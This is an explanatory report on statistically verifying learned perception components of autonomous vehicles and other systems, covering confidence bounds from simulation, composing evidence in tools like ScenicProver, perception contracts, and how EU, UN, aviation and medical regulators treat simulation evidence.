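Suppose, as in the retraining example, that 100,000 simulated runs give a lower bound of 0.9914 on p_sim with 97.5% confidence. In 3,000 fresh paired runs, the real car fails 24 times, and the simulated car fails in the same 24 situations. Then b is at most 0.0012 with 97.5% confidence, so p_real is at least 0.9902 with 95% confidence. The 3,000 real runs alone would give a lower bound of only 0.989.

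This comparison validates the simulator without measuring any distance between images. But at the California team's pace of 25 runs per half-day, 3,000 runs would take 60 working days. The engineer also has to measure b again after retraining, because the new network may react to rendering flaws that the old one ignored.

### Checking perception errors in a new environment

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) compare the perception system's errors instead of the images. They divide the vehicle's states into small cells and record what the perception system reports in each cell. From these records they compute Clopper–Pearson intervals for the probability of each report. An exhaustive model checker then finds the lowest probability of a safe run compatible with the intervals.

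When the vehicle moves to a new environment, applying Bayes' theorem to newly collected data gives the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. This gives a nested guarantee. With probability 1 − γ, the model still describes the system, and in that case a run is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

In one experiment, a simulated vehicle drove to a target whose position it could estimate only roughly. The probability that the model still applied was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four data sets from the original environment, and zero for ten environments with a large added error. In those ten environments, the vehicle's success rate was between 2.5% and 50.5% instead of 100%. The method clearly detects large changes. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not conclusively classify them, and even for the unchanged environment the probability was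 well below 95%. Wider intervals would raise that probability but lower the safety bound.

The theorem requires the new error rates to fit the model in every cell at once, but the experiments report the median over the cells. The median can be high even if the model is wrong in many cells, so the reported values do not establish the nested guarantee. All the environments were also simulated, so the experiments do not show how well the method works with a real camera.

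### Statistically verified controllers on real hardware

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) combines training with statistical model checking. Its program trains a neural controller, tests it on newly drawn simulated situations, and adds any failures to the training set before testing again. Once a controller passes, the program enlarges the region of starting states and repeats the process. The tests give 99% confidence that at most 1% of the final controllers' simulated runs break a safety limit or miss a performance target. This confidence applies to each test separately, not to the whole series of attempts.

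The researchers then ran controllers on a real cart that balances a pole and on a real quadrotor drone. One version of each controller had trained with random noise in its observations and actions, and the other had not. Both versions passed verification without a violation. On the real cart without external disturbances, however, the version trained with noise settled within 58 to 85 time steps, while the other took 699 to 941.

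Controllers from the first training stage, verified only on the smallest region, transferred poorly. The cart controller trained without noise failed to stabilise the pole, and neither drone controller could complete a course in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator than the one used for verification. The drone controllers may have struggled partly because verification covered flights to a single target and the course had several.

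The final drone controllers completed the real course, even in the wind from a large fan. A conventional controller with a safety proof failed in that wind. Its proof relied on a simplified linear model of the drone, so differences between the model and the real system can also invalidate a proof's guarantee.

The hardware results are scores, settling times and tracking errors, which do not bound p_real. Curcio and colleagues leave a closer link between statistical verification and real-world guarantees to future work.

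## Using the estimate as an assumption in a system-level argument

A regulator cares whether the car keeps its distance, which depends on the controller and the brakes as well as the camera network. An engineer may be able to prove that the gap to the vehicle ahead stays above 5 m in every run where the reported distance is within 2 m of the true one and the brakes work as specified. The proof assumes the network is this accurate, but the engineer can support that assumption only by testing. It is therefore a statistically discharged assumption, meaning that it rests on a probability bound from tests instead of a proof.

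The proof shows that every run that satisfies the premises is safe, so the probability of a safe run is at least the probability that a run satisfies the premises. If the brakes never fail and the network meets its contract with probability at least 0.99, at 95% confidence, then the car keeps its distance with probability at least 0.99, also at 95% confidence. The true probability may be much higher, because a car can keep its distance even when the network is wrong by 3 m.

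If the brakes can fail too, a run can be unsafe only if at least one premise fails. The failure probabilities therefore add up at worst, which gives

P(safe) ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1.

If two premises each hold with probability at least 0.99, then both hold with probability at least 0.98, even if the same icy road affects both the camera and the brakes. If the failures were independent, the engineer could multiply the probabilities, but that would raise the bound only to 0.9801.

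### What to record with the premise

The bound is meaningful only together with the conditions under which the engineer obtained it.

| Item | Example | Possible mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Error at most 2 m in every frame if visibility stays above 100 m | Using the bound in a proof that needs 1 m |
| Input distribution | Scenic program and map, with versions | Applying the bound in a rainier city |
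| Simulator | Name, version and settings | Overlooking a known rendering fault |
| Component version | Checksum of the network's weights | Giving a retrained network the old bound |
| Rest of the system | Versions of the controller and vehicle model | Keeping the bound after a change of controller |
| Result | p ≥ 0.99, c = 95%, 299 passes in 299 runs, none discarded | Combining several bounds without adding up their errors |

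ScenicProver, the tool by Vin and colleagues, prints much of this automatically. The published printouts list the contract, p, c, the counts of passes, failures and rejected runs, the name of the Scenic file, and a hash of the scenario, which helps to detect later changes. They do not identify the simulator or the version of the tested component.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping contracts as versioned documents that change with the model, its training data and its operating conditions. They also identify combining different kinds of evidence as an open research challenge.

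### How ScenicProver combines evidence

In ScenicProver, a verification procedure takes a distribution of runs and a confidence level, and returns a lower bound on the probability that a contract holds. The rules for combining these bounds require every procedure to be sound. The evidence can take three forms:

- **Test.** The tool simulates runs, counts the passes and computes the Clopper–Pearson bound.
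- **Proof.** The user writes a proof in Lean 4, a language with an automatic proof checker. The bound is 1 if the checker accepts the proof and 0 if it does not. A bound of 0 is useless but always correct.
- **Assumption.** The user enters a probability and a confidence level, and the tool treats them as the result of a sound procedure.

The Lean proofs can cover components written in a small part of Scenic, mainly arithmetic, rounding, minima and maxima. That is enough for a braking rule or a median filter, but not for a camera network.

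The tool then combines the contracts. It can replace a contract with a weaker one that follows from it, which leaves p and c unchanged. When it joins two contracts, for the same component or different ones, the result has bound p₁ + p₂ − 1 and confidence c₁c₂.

Multiplying the confidence levels requires independent evidence, meaning that whether one bound is correct does not affect the probability that the other is. Separate sets of simulations meet this condition, but ScenicProver can also test several contracts on the same runs, which generally makes the resulting bounds dependent.

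Without assuming independence, the confidence that both bounds hold is at least c₁ + c₂ − 1, because the permitted errors at worst add up. For two bounds at 99.9%, this gives 99.8%, while multiplying the confidences, which requires independence, gives 99.8001%. For ten bounds at 99%, the figures are 90% and 90.4%. An engineer can therefore drop the independence assumption with very little loss of confidence.

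When the same runs test several contracts, counting the runs in which all of them hold is better than bounding each contract separately. Suppose two of 1,000 runs break the camera's contract and two others break the brakes' contract. With four failures, the 95% lower bound on the probability that both contracts hold is 0.9909. Separate bounds at 97.5% confidence are 0.9928 each, which combine to only 0.9856.

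Dividing a test among components does not save runs by itself. To show that the car is safe with probability 0.99 from three tested contracts, we must show that each contract fails in at most a third of 1% of runs. At 95% confidence overall, this takes 1,227 failure-free runs per contract, whereas testing the whole car takes 299. Composition is worthwhile when some premises come from proofs or suppliers, or when testing a component takes much less time than simulating the car.

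### Proving one region and testing the rest

Vin and colleagues introduce an operation called the weak merge for a component with a proof that covers only some conditions. If A₁ is the condition under which the first contract applies, the merged contract holds with probability at least

p₁ × P(A₁) + p₂ × (1 − P(A₁)),

where p₂ is the bound for runs outside A₁. For example, if a proof covers 35% of runs and tests show a probability of at least 0.95 in the rest, the result is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.95 = 0.9675. The merged contract promises only that one of the two original guarantees holds, so the operation is most useful when both guarantees are the same.

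ScenicProver does not require the value of P(A₁). It draws scenes from the Scenic program, counts those in the proved region as passes without simulating them, and simulates the others. It then applies the Clopper–Pearson formula to the combined results. This saves time only if the starting scene determines which region a run belongs to, as it does when the weather is fixed from the start.

### The emergency-braking study

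The car in the braking case study takes the median of the distance readings from its radar, laser and stand-in camera. The simulated radar may read too high when the vehicle ahead is narrow, and the simulated laser may read too low in rain or snow. The user assumes that the radar is accurate to 0.1 m for vehicles at least 1.8 m wide, and that the laser is equally accurate in suitable weather. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is too. A Lean proof covers these scenes, which are about 35% of the total.

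A second Lean proof shows that the controller brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too small. The user assumes an accurate speedometer, simplified physics, and brakes that work as specified with probability 99%, at 99.9% confidence. The table compares two arguments, each after eight hours of simulation.

| | Perception tested everywhere | Perception partly proved |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs, without rejected ones | 3,594 | 3,643 |
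| Runs counted as passes without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
| Runs with inaccurate perception | 220 | 197 |
| Share of runs with accurate perception | 93.88% | 96.43% |
| Lower bound for perception, 99.9% confidence | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the car, 99.8% confidence | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The partly proved argument reached 93.27% after only 15 minutes. Vin and colleagues conclude that their method gives a stronger result than testing the whole system with the same budget.

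But the weaker argument tests only whether perception is accurate, then subtracts one percentage point for the assumed brakes. A direct test of the whole car would count the runs in which the gap stayed above 5 m. If it had done so in all 3,594 runs, the bound for the car would have been 99.8%, far above both results. The study therefore shows that the sensor guarantees are valuable for testing perception, but not that composition is better than testing the whole car.

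The two arguments' estimates also differ by more than chance can explain. Both estimate how often the same perception system is accurate under the same Scenic program, but the results, 93.88% and 96.43%, are more than five standard errors apart. The counts would be consistent if perception had failed in roughly 7% of runs in the supposedly proved region. Either the simulated radar or laser sometimes failed to meet its assumed guarantee, or the two tests sampled different kinds of runs. A hundred simulations inside the proved region would almost certainly have revealed a 7% failure rate.

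The car's contract also has strict assumptions. One is that the next distance exactly equals the present distance minus the relative speed. If simulated traffic obeys this equation only approximately, many runs satisfy the contract vacuously, and the 94.59% figure is weak evidence of how often the car keeps its distance.

### The drone study

A revised version of the paper adds a study of a drone that flies along a wall in wind. The drone must stay more than 1 m from the wall and the floor, and move closer when it is too far away. A satellite receiver and a camera-based motion estimator provide its position. Both are stand-ins that add errors to the true position, so this study does not test a learned component either.

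The user assumes that both sensors are accurate to 0.3 m under good conditions and that the drone follows its commands closely enough when the wind is moderate. Lean proofs cover the controllers and the median filter. Together, these premises cover 53% of scenes, and the tool simulates the rest.

In eight hours, the tool simulated 1,738 drone flights outside the proved region and counted another 1,980 scenes as passes because they fell inside it. No flight failed, so the lower bound on the probability of success is 99.81% at 99.9% confidence. The comparison here, which tests the whole drone, completed 1,752 flights without a failure, giving a lower bound of 99.61%. The proof roughly doubled the number of passes, which roughly halved the upper bound on the failure probability.

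The 99.9% confidence covers only sampling error. The tool assumes that the sensor and flight contracts hold with probability one, so if a manufacturer's guarantee is false, the confidence does not apply to the result.

### When an unchanged camera keeps its bound

Vin and colleagues say that composition lets developers re-test only the components that have changed. Their rules do not fully support this, because every tested bound refers to runs of the complete system. For example, the controller determines how close the car gets to other vehicles, and therefore which images the camera network receives.

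Suppose the network satisfies its contract in 99.9% of runs in which the gap never falls below 10 m, and in 96% of the others. With the old controller, the gap falls below 10 m in 5% of runs, so p is 0.997. A new controller brakes later, which raises that share to 30%. Now p is 0.987, although the network has not changed, so the engineer can't use the old claim that p is at least 0.99 in an argument about the new car.

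A proved contract holds for every run, so it remains valid after any such change. A tested bound also remains valid if the change cannot affect the network's inputs, for example if it only alters a warning sound.

If a new controller rarely behaves differently from the old one, the engineer can re-use recorded simulations. For each recording, the engineer feeds the old inputs to the new controller and compares the commands at every step. If all the commands are identical, the new car would have produced the same run from the same random draws. Therefore

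p_new ≥ P(the old run satisfies the contract and the commands are identical throughout).

Suppose the network broke its contract in 30 of 10,000 recorded runs, and the controllers give different outputs in 20 others. The remaining 9,950 runs count as passes, so p_new is at least 0.9937 with 95% confidence, and this bound requires no new simulation. The argument requires deterministic components, which ScenicProver also assumes, and a new controller that nobody tuned on these recordings.

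This works well for a rule that applies only in unusual situations. But a controller with slightly different braking strength would give different commands in almost every run, so hardly any recordings would count and the engineer would have to simulate the new car. ScenicProver simulates the complete system even to test one component, so re-testing the camera's contract takes as long as re-testing the car.

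A bound for each state of the car would remain valid under a much wider range of changes. If the network misjudges the distance with probability at most q in every possible state, a run of 500 frames contains an error with probability at most 500q, whatever the controller does. But to limit the probability of an error to 1% per run, q must be at most 0.00002, and showing this takes about 150,000 failure-free trials for each kind of state. The state must also include everything that affects the images and lasts from one frame to the next, such as the colour of the lorry ahead.

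### Perception contracts

A fixed limit of 2 m is easy to test, but it may be stricter than the car needs. An error of 10 m could be harmless when the vehicle ahead is 80 m away but cause a collision when it is 12 m away. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) instead derive the permitted error from the safety proof.

The argument begins with a controller that is safe when it receives the true values. The safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A perception contract is a set of pairs of true values and estimates for which the controller still preserves the invariant when it acts on the estimate. For example, the contract can allow a larger error when a car is in the middle of its lane than when it is near the edge.

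Astorga and colleagues' program learns the contract from images with known true values. It proposes a formula that includes all the observed pairs, and a verifier checks whether the formula preserves the invariant. If not, the verifier returns a counterexample and the program tries again. They applied this to a lane-keeping vehicle and to a farm robot that drives between rows of crops.

If an invariant requires the vehicle to move towards the centre of the lane at every step, even a very accurate network will violate it, because a tiny error near the centre can put the estimate on the wrong side. Astorga and colleagues therefore impose the requirement only when the vehicle is far enough from the centre.

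Astorga and colleagues' theorem guarantees safety if the network meets the perception contract in *every* reachable state. Testing cannot establish this, and they say only that it gives confidence, without attaching a probability. A network that meets the contract on 99.9% of test images does not satisfy the theorem's condition.

The engineer can still combine the theorem with statistical model checking. The proof goes step by step, so the same reasoning shows that a single run is safe if the network meets the contract at every step of that run. The engineer can test whole runs for this property and use the resulting p and c as a premise. For the braking car, p would probably be higher than with a 2 m limit, because harmless errors would no longer count as failures.

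A perception contract depends on the controller and the invariant, so a new controller generally requires a new contract. The contract is less sensitive to other changes. For example, an estimate that meets the contract on a dry road would also be safe on a wet one if the model used in the proof includes wet roads. But the network may produce a different estimate on a wet road because the images look different.

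Related methods vary this idea. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) learns a bound on the error of each estimate, so that the controller can allow for it while driving. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) maps the network's output back to the states that could have produced it. Li, Ji and colleagues extend perception contracts from safety to stability, and use them to find the operating conditions in which a vision-based landing system remains stable.

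### Contracts with probabilities

Other researchers include the probability in the contract itself. *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts* (Hampus and Nyberg) gives rules for proving that several components' contracts together imply the system's contract, and illustrates them with an emergency-braking example. *Towards Probabilistic Contracts for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blohm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2025) also covers such contracts. Vin and colleagues consider these theories similar to their own, but say the theories are mainly abstract and deal less with how to verify a component's contract.

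A proof from such contracts can assume that the camera network meets its contract with probability at least 0.99. If a test supports this assumption with 95% confidence, the engineer can treat it as certain in the proof and then state the conclusion with 95% confidence, because the conclusion can be false only if an assumption is false.

Hampus and Nyberg's rules can also be used to derive that certain quantities are independent. Independence makes little difference when every component has to work, as the 0.98 and 0.9801 for the camera and brakes showed, but a great deal when one component can replace another. Suppose the car needs only one of two sensors, and each fails in 1% of runs. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail in 0.01% of runs. If the same fog blinds both, they may fail together in as many as 1% of runs. An engineer who cannot prove independence has to test for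 joint failures directly, and it takes 29,956 runs without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that they occur in at most 0.01% of runs.

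## What regulators accept as simulation evidence

The manufacturer of the braking car may have a sound bound on p and good evidence about its simulator, but the regulator decides how much weight to give them. Regulators differ on whether simulation may replace physical tests, what a manufacturer must show about its simulator, whether the rules set a probability or a confidence level, and whether to accept a claim about a single learned component.

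### Driverless vehicles in the European Union

The EU has had detailed rules since 2022. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a national authority has to approve the automated driving system of a fully automated vehicle before the manufacturer can sell vehicles of that type. The regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a defined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. A car with a human driver falls outside it, so suppose that the manufacturer puts its camera network into a driverless shuttle. (A separate United Nations regulation on driver assistance has its own annex on the credibility of simulation tools.)

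An approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, which the manufacturer cannot replace with simulation. In one of these tests, which closely resembles the Scenic program for the braking car, the shuttle follows a vehicle that brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² or harder. The test covers straight and curved roads, the shuttle's whole speed range, and cars, motorcycles and bicycles as the vehicle ahead.

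The authority chooses the test conditions instead of drawing them at random, so the results do not estimate p. There are also too few tests to give a useful bound. The manufacturer must still show that the vehicle remains safely controlled in conditions that nobody has tested physically, and simulation statistics are most useful for this.

### What the manufacturer must show about the simulator

The manufacturer has to document the simulator's credibility in a "simulation handbook" before the authority accepts simulated results. The table shows how some of the requirements apply to the braking network.

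| Requirement | Example for the braking network |
|---|---|
| Keep every simulator version that produced certification data, and trace each result to its set-up | Store the Scenic program, map and simulator settings with the 300 runs |
| Be able to repeat random simulations exactly | Replay a failed run from its seed |
| Find the parameters with the greatest influence on the results | Check whether rain rendering affects p more than tyre friction does |
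| Compare simulated and physical results, and justify the permitted difference | Compare distance errors in simulated and real images of the same scene |
| Carry uncertainty in the inputs, parameters and model structure through to the results | Report how much p changes under different rain models |

The second requirement is hard to meet because driving software can behave differently when a simulation is repeated, as it did in the Californian study.

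The regulation also calls for manufacturers to separate uncertainty due to randomness from uncertainty due to imperfect modelling. The simulation gap is the second kind, so manufacturers have to allow for it with a safety margin on top of the confidence interval.

The manufacturer chooses the metrics for comparing simulation with reality and sets the permitted difference, but it must justify both. The regulation does not prescribe a statistical method. The authority can check the documents and run its own physical tests, but it may not overrule the manufacturer's judgement of its simulation team's expertise. The JRC, the Commission's research service, has written technical guidance on assessing simulators.

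### An indicative target and no confidence level

The regulation gives a probability only in a footnote, as an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify doing so. The manufacturer also sets the acceptance criteria, and the regulation does not specify how confident the manufacturer must be that the vehicle meets them.

Showing with 95% confidence that the death rate is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour takes about 30 million simulated hours without a death. A thousand machines simulating in real time would need 3.4 years. The braking network's requirement of θ = 0.99, by contrast, allows about 0.72 contract failures an hour. A shuttle with that failure rate could meet the footnote's target only if fewer than one contract failure in 7 million led to a death.

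The manufacturer also has to show that the system does not raise the risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so an average over all conditions is not enough. A network that does well overall but badly on wet nights could easily fail the per-scenario requirement.

For some situations the regulation replaces probabilities with a formula. If another vehicle cuts in, the shuttle must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is at least

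v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the speed difference, β the shuttle's maximum deceleration, ρ the delay before it brakes, and τ the time it takes to reach full braking. With β = 6 m/s², ρ = 0.1 s and τ = 0.3 s, a speed difference of 50 km/h gives 1.41 seconds. The rule applies if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. It allows no failures in this range, which is more than testing can prove.

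*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026, mainly for automated parking, and left the credibility assessment unchanged. For parking, however, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, and the system must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. The amendment prepares for unlimited sales of self-parking cars, whereas the existing small-series scheme allows 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year.

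After approval, the manufacturer must report serious collisions without delay and show every year that performance on the road is consistent with the earlier assessment. These reports can reveal a simulation gap, but they would do so slowly if the measure is deaths. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving day and night would need 2.3 years to accumulate 30 million hours.

### A claim about one network

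The authority approves the complete driving system, so a bound for the camera network is not sufficient for approval, but it can support the manufacturer's safety argument. The hazard analysis must trace component faults to their effects and accidents back to their causes. The manufacturer must also demonstrate that perception copes with bad sensor data and adverse weather. Statistical evidence that an assumption about the network holds could support either the hazard analysis or this demonstration, provided that the rest of the argument shows what happens when the network is wrong.

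The EU's general *Conditions for the use of virtual testing methods* cover components, but only in the sense of parts, such as lamps, that can be approved separately. A neural network that processes camera images inside a driving system has no approval of its own.

Retraining produces a new version that the manufacturer must be able to identify. If a software change alters a function the regulation covers, the software's identification must change too. The regulation doesn't specify how many test runs the new version needs.

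### The new United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved two texts that set the same technical requirements for automated driving. One is a global technical regulation, which each country applies through its own law. According to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), twelve parties voted for it, including China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, and three abstained.

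The other is a UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, under which countries recognise one another's approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force about a month after the vote, which conflicts with this timetable.

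Both texts centre on a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The draft set no single numerical limit for performance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative, presenting the drafts in March, said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

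Simulation is one of three kinds of test evidence, alongside track tests and driving on public roads. UN News reports that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a late amendment that requires the manufacturer to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, a company that works with developers of automated vehicles, quotes a paragraph that requires assessors to check the combined coverage of all three kinds. Foretellix reads this to mean that evidence of one kind can close a gap in another if the manufacturer documents how.

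Much will depend on how authorities interpret such wording. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists a draft guide that was due to go before the responsible working party in September 2026.

### Britain and the United States

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise self-driving vehicles. The safety principles under the Act must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act itself does not express this standard as a probability. The government planned to bring the full scheme into operation in the second half of 2027.

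Britain and the European Commission have also proposed rules for virtual testing as an optional alternative to physical tests across UN vehicle regulations, using the new automated-driving regulation as a model. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a workshop on the proposal left several issues open, including the qualifications of the authorities, the levels of credibility, and how to deal with uncertainties and safety margins.

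In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a new model before sale. Those standards contain no general test of how well an automated system drives. A manufacturer therefore doesn't need regulators to accept its simulator, but it may have to defend its simulations later, in an investigation or in court. Because the United States voted for the global regulation, its government must start its own process for considering the regulation but need not adopt it. In January 2026 the US representative announced that the government intended to publish the draft for public comment.

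### Aviation

Aviation sets numerical limits on failure probability for systems, but not for software. For a large aeroplane, a failure that would be catastrophic should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, assigns no failure rate to a program and instead requires more rigorous development and checking the worse the consequences of an error would be. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, so simulation alone cannot realistically justify a learned component whose failure alone could cause a crash.

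The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has separate guidance for machine learning. Its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It treats the learned part as something to assess in its own right. The applicant has to define the conditions in which it will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and give quantified bounds on how well performance will carry over to new data. A bound like the one for the braking network fits this approach well, but the applicant still has to verify the part again after integrating it into the aircraft system.

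The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first formal proposal for specifications on trustworthy AI, and held a consultation on it until February 2026. A joint industry standard, SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324, was still a draft in 2025. After the standards bodies publish it, an aviation authority must still recognise it before applicants can use it to show compliance.

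Simulation statistics have already helped support the approval of equipment in one area of aviation, collision avoidance. Developers of the ACAS Xa system simulated very large numbers of encounters between aircraft, drawn from models based on radar recordings, and compared the probability of a near collision with and without the system. These results, together with flight tests, supported the 2018 standard DO-385, which the US aviation authority later used as a basis for approving equipment. However, ACAS Xa chooses its advice from tables computed by optimisation, not from a trained network, and the radar recordings gave its developers a far better basis for their input distribution than most makers of learned components have.

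### Medical devices

Simulation has most clearly replaced another kind of test in diabetes research. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua as a substitute for animal trials of automatic insulin control. It contained 300 virtual patients, with 100 each of adults, adolescents and children. A research group could test its control algorithm on them and then apply to begin trials in people.

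The simulated results did not replace those trials. Control-IQ, a product that grew out of this research, received FDA authorisation in December 2019 after a six-month trial with 168 participants. The FDA had good reason to want human data, because the 2008 simulator did not model how a person's response to insulin varies over the day, and more virtual patients with the same omission could not have revealed its effect. Control-IQ's algorithm was a conventional controller, so this precedent does not settle how the FDA would treat a learned one.

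In November 2023 the FDA issued general guidance on the credibility of computational models in medical device submissions. The required evidence depends on how much the model influences a decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. A simulation that helps to choose a prototype needs less support than one that replaces a clinical test. The guidance sets no universal accuracy limit or confidence level. It applies to models built on physics or physiology, not to purely data-driven ones, so it could cover a simulated patient but not the neural network that controls the patient's insulin.

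The FDA has a different instrument for retrained networks, the predetermined change control plan. In it, the manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make, how it will retrain and test the device, and what results each new version must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

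This nearly meets the statistical requirements for retraining, if the plan also divides the permitted error among the updates and states where the fresh test data will come from.

### Standards that are not law

The technical standard UL 4600, first published in 2020 and in its third edition since 2023, requires the developer of an autonomous product to provide a safety case. The developer must justify its simulation results and safety metrics, but the standard prescribes no failure probability. ISO 34502 (2022) is a framework for scenario-based testing of automated driving. It calls for systematic coverage of reasonably foreseeable situations and uses a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark for the system.

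ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the most relevant to the braking network because it directly addresses the AI parts of a road vehicle. Engineers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, then argue from data, tests and analysis that the component meets them. If they offer a pass rate as evidence, they have to explain why the test data represent the intended conditions. The document does not give a value for θ or the confidence level.

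None of these standards is a law. A manufacturer can follow all of them without gaining permission to sell a vehicle, though a contract, a regulation or a court may give them weight. The EU regulation on driverless vehicles does so indirectly, by requiring assessors to be competent in two older standards, ISO 26262 on faults and ISO/PAS 21448 on hazards that arise without a fault.

### Should regulators fix a number?

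The case for a fixed threshold is strongest where manufacturers set their own criteria. One manufacturer might test its braking network against θ = 0.99 and another against 0.9999, and both could claim that their networks passed. A common threshold would make these claims comparable and give an authority a clear reason to refuse approval. It would also stop manufacturers from choosing the threshold after seeing the results.

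A threshold θ on the pass probability p means little unless the regulator also fixes the contract, the length of a run, the simulator and the input distribution, because p depends on all of them. A manufacturer free to choose the situations could raise p by adding easy roads, or fog that makes the contract pass vacuously. If the regulator published an official scenario program, manufacturers could train for it. The bound would still be valid for that program if the test used fresh seeds, but it would become less informative about real roads. For deaths and other very rare events, a strict enough threshold might also require more runs than anyone could simulate.

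These objections apply much less to a fixed confidence level. A regulator could require 95% or 99.9% confidence from a sound procedure, on runs not used in training, and let θ depend on the component's role. This would require little extra simulation, because raising the confidence level adds far fewer runs than making θ stricter. The simulation gap would still need its own margin, and nobody has yet settled how large that margin should be.
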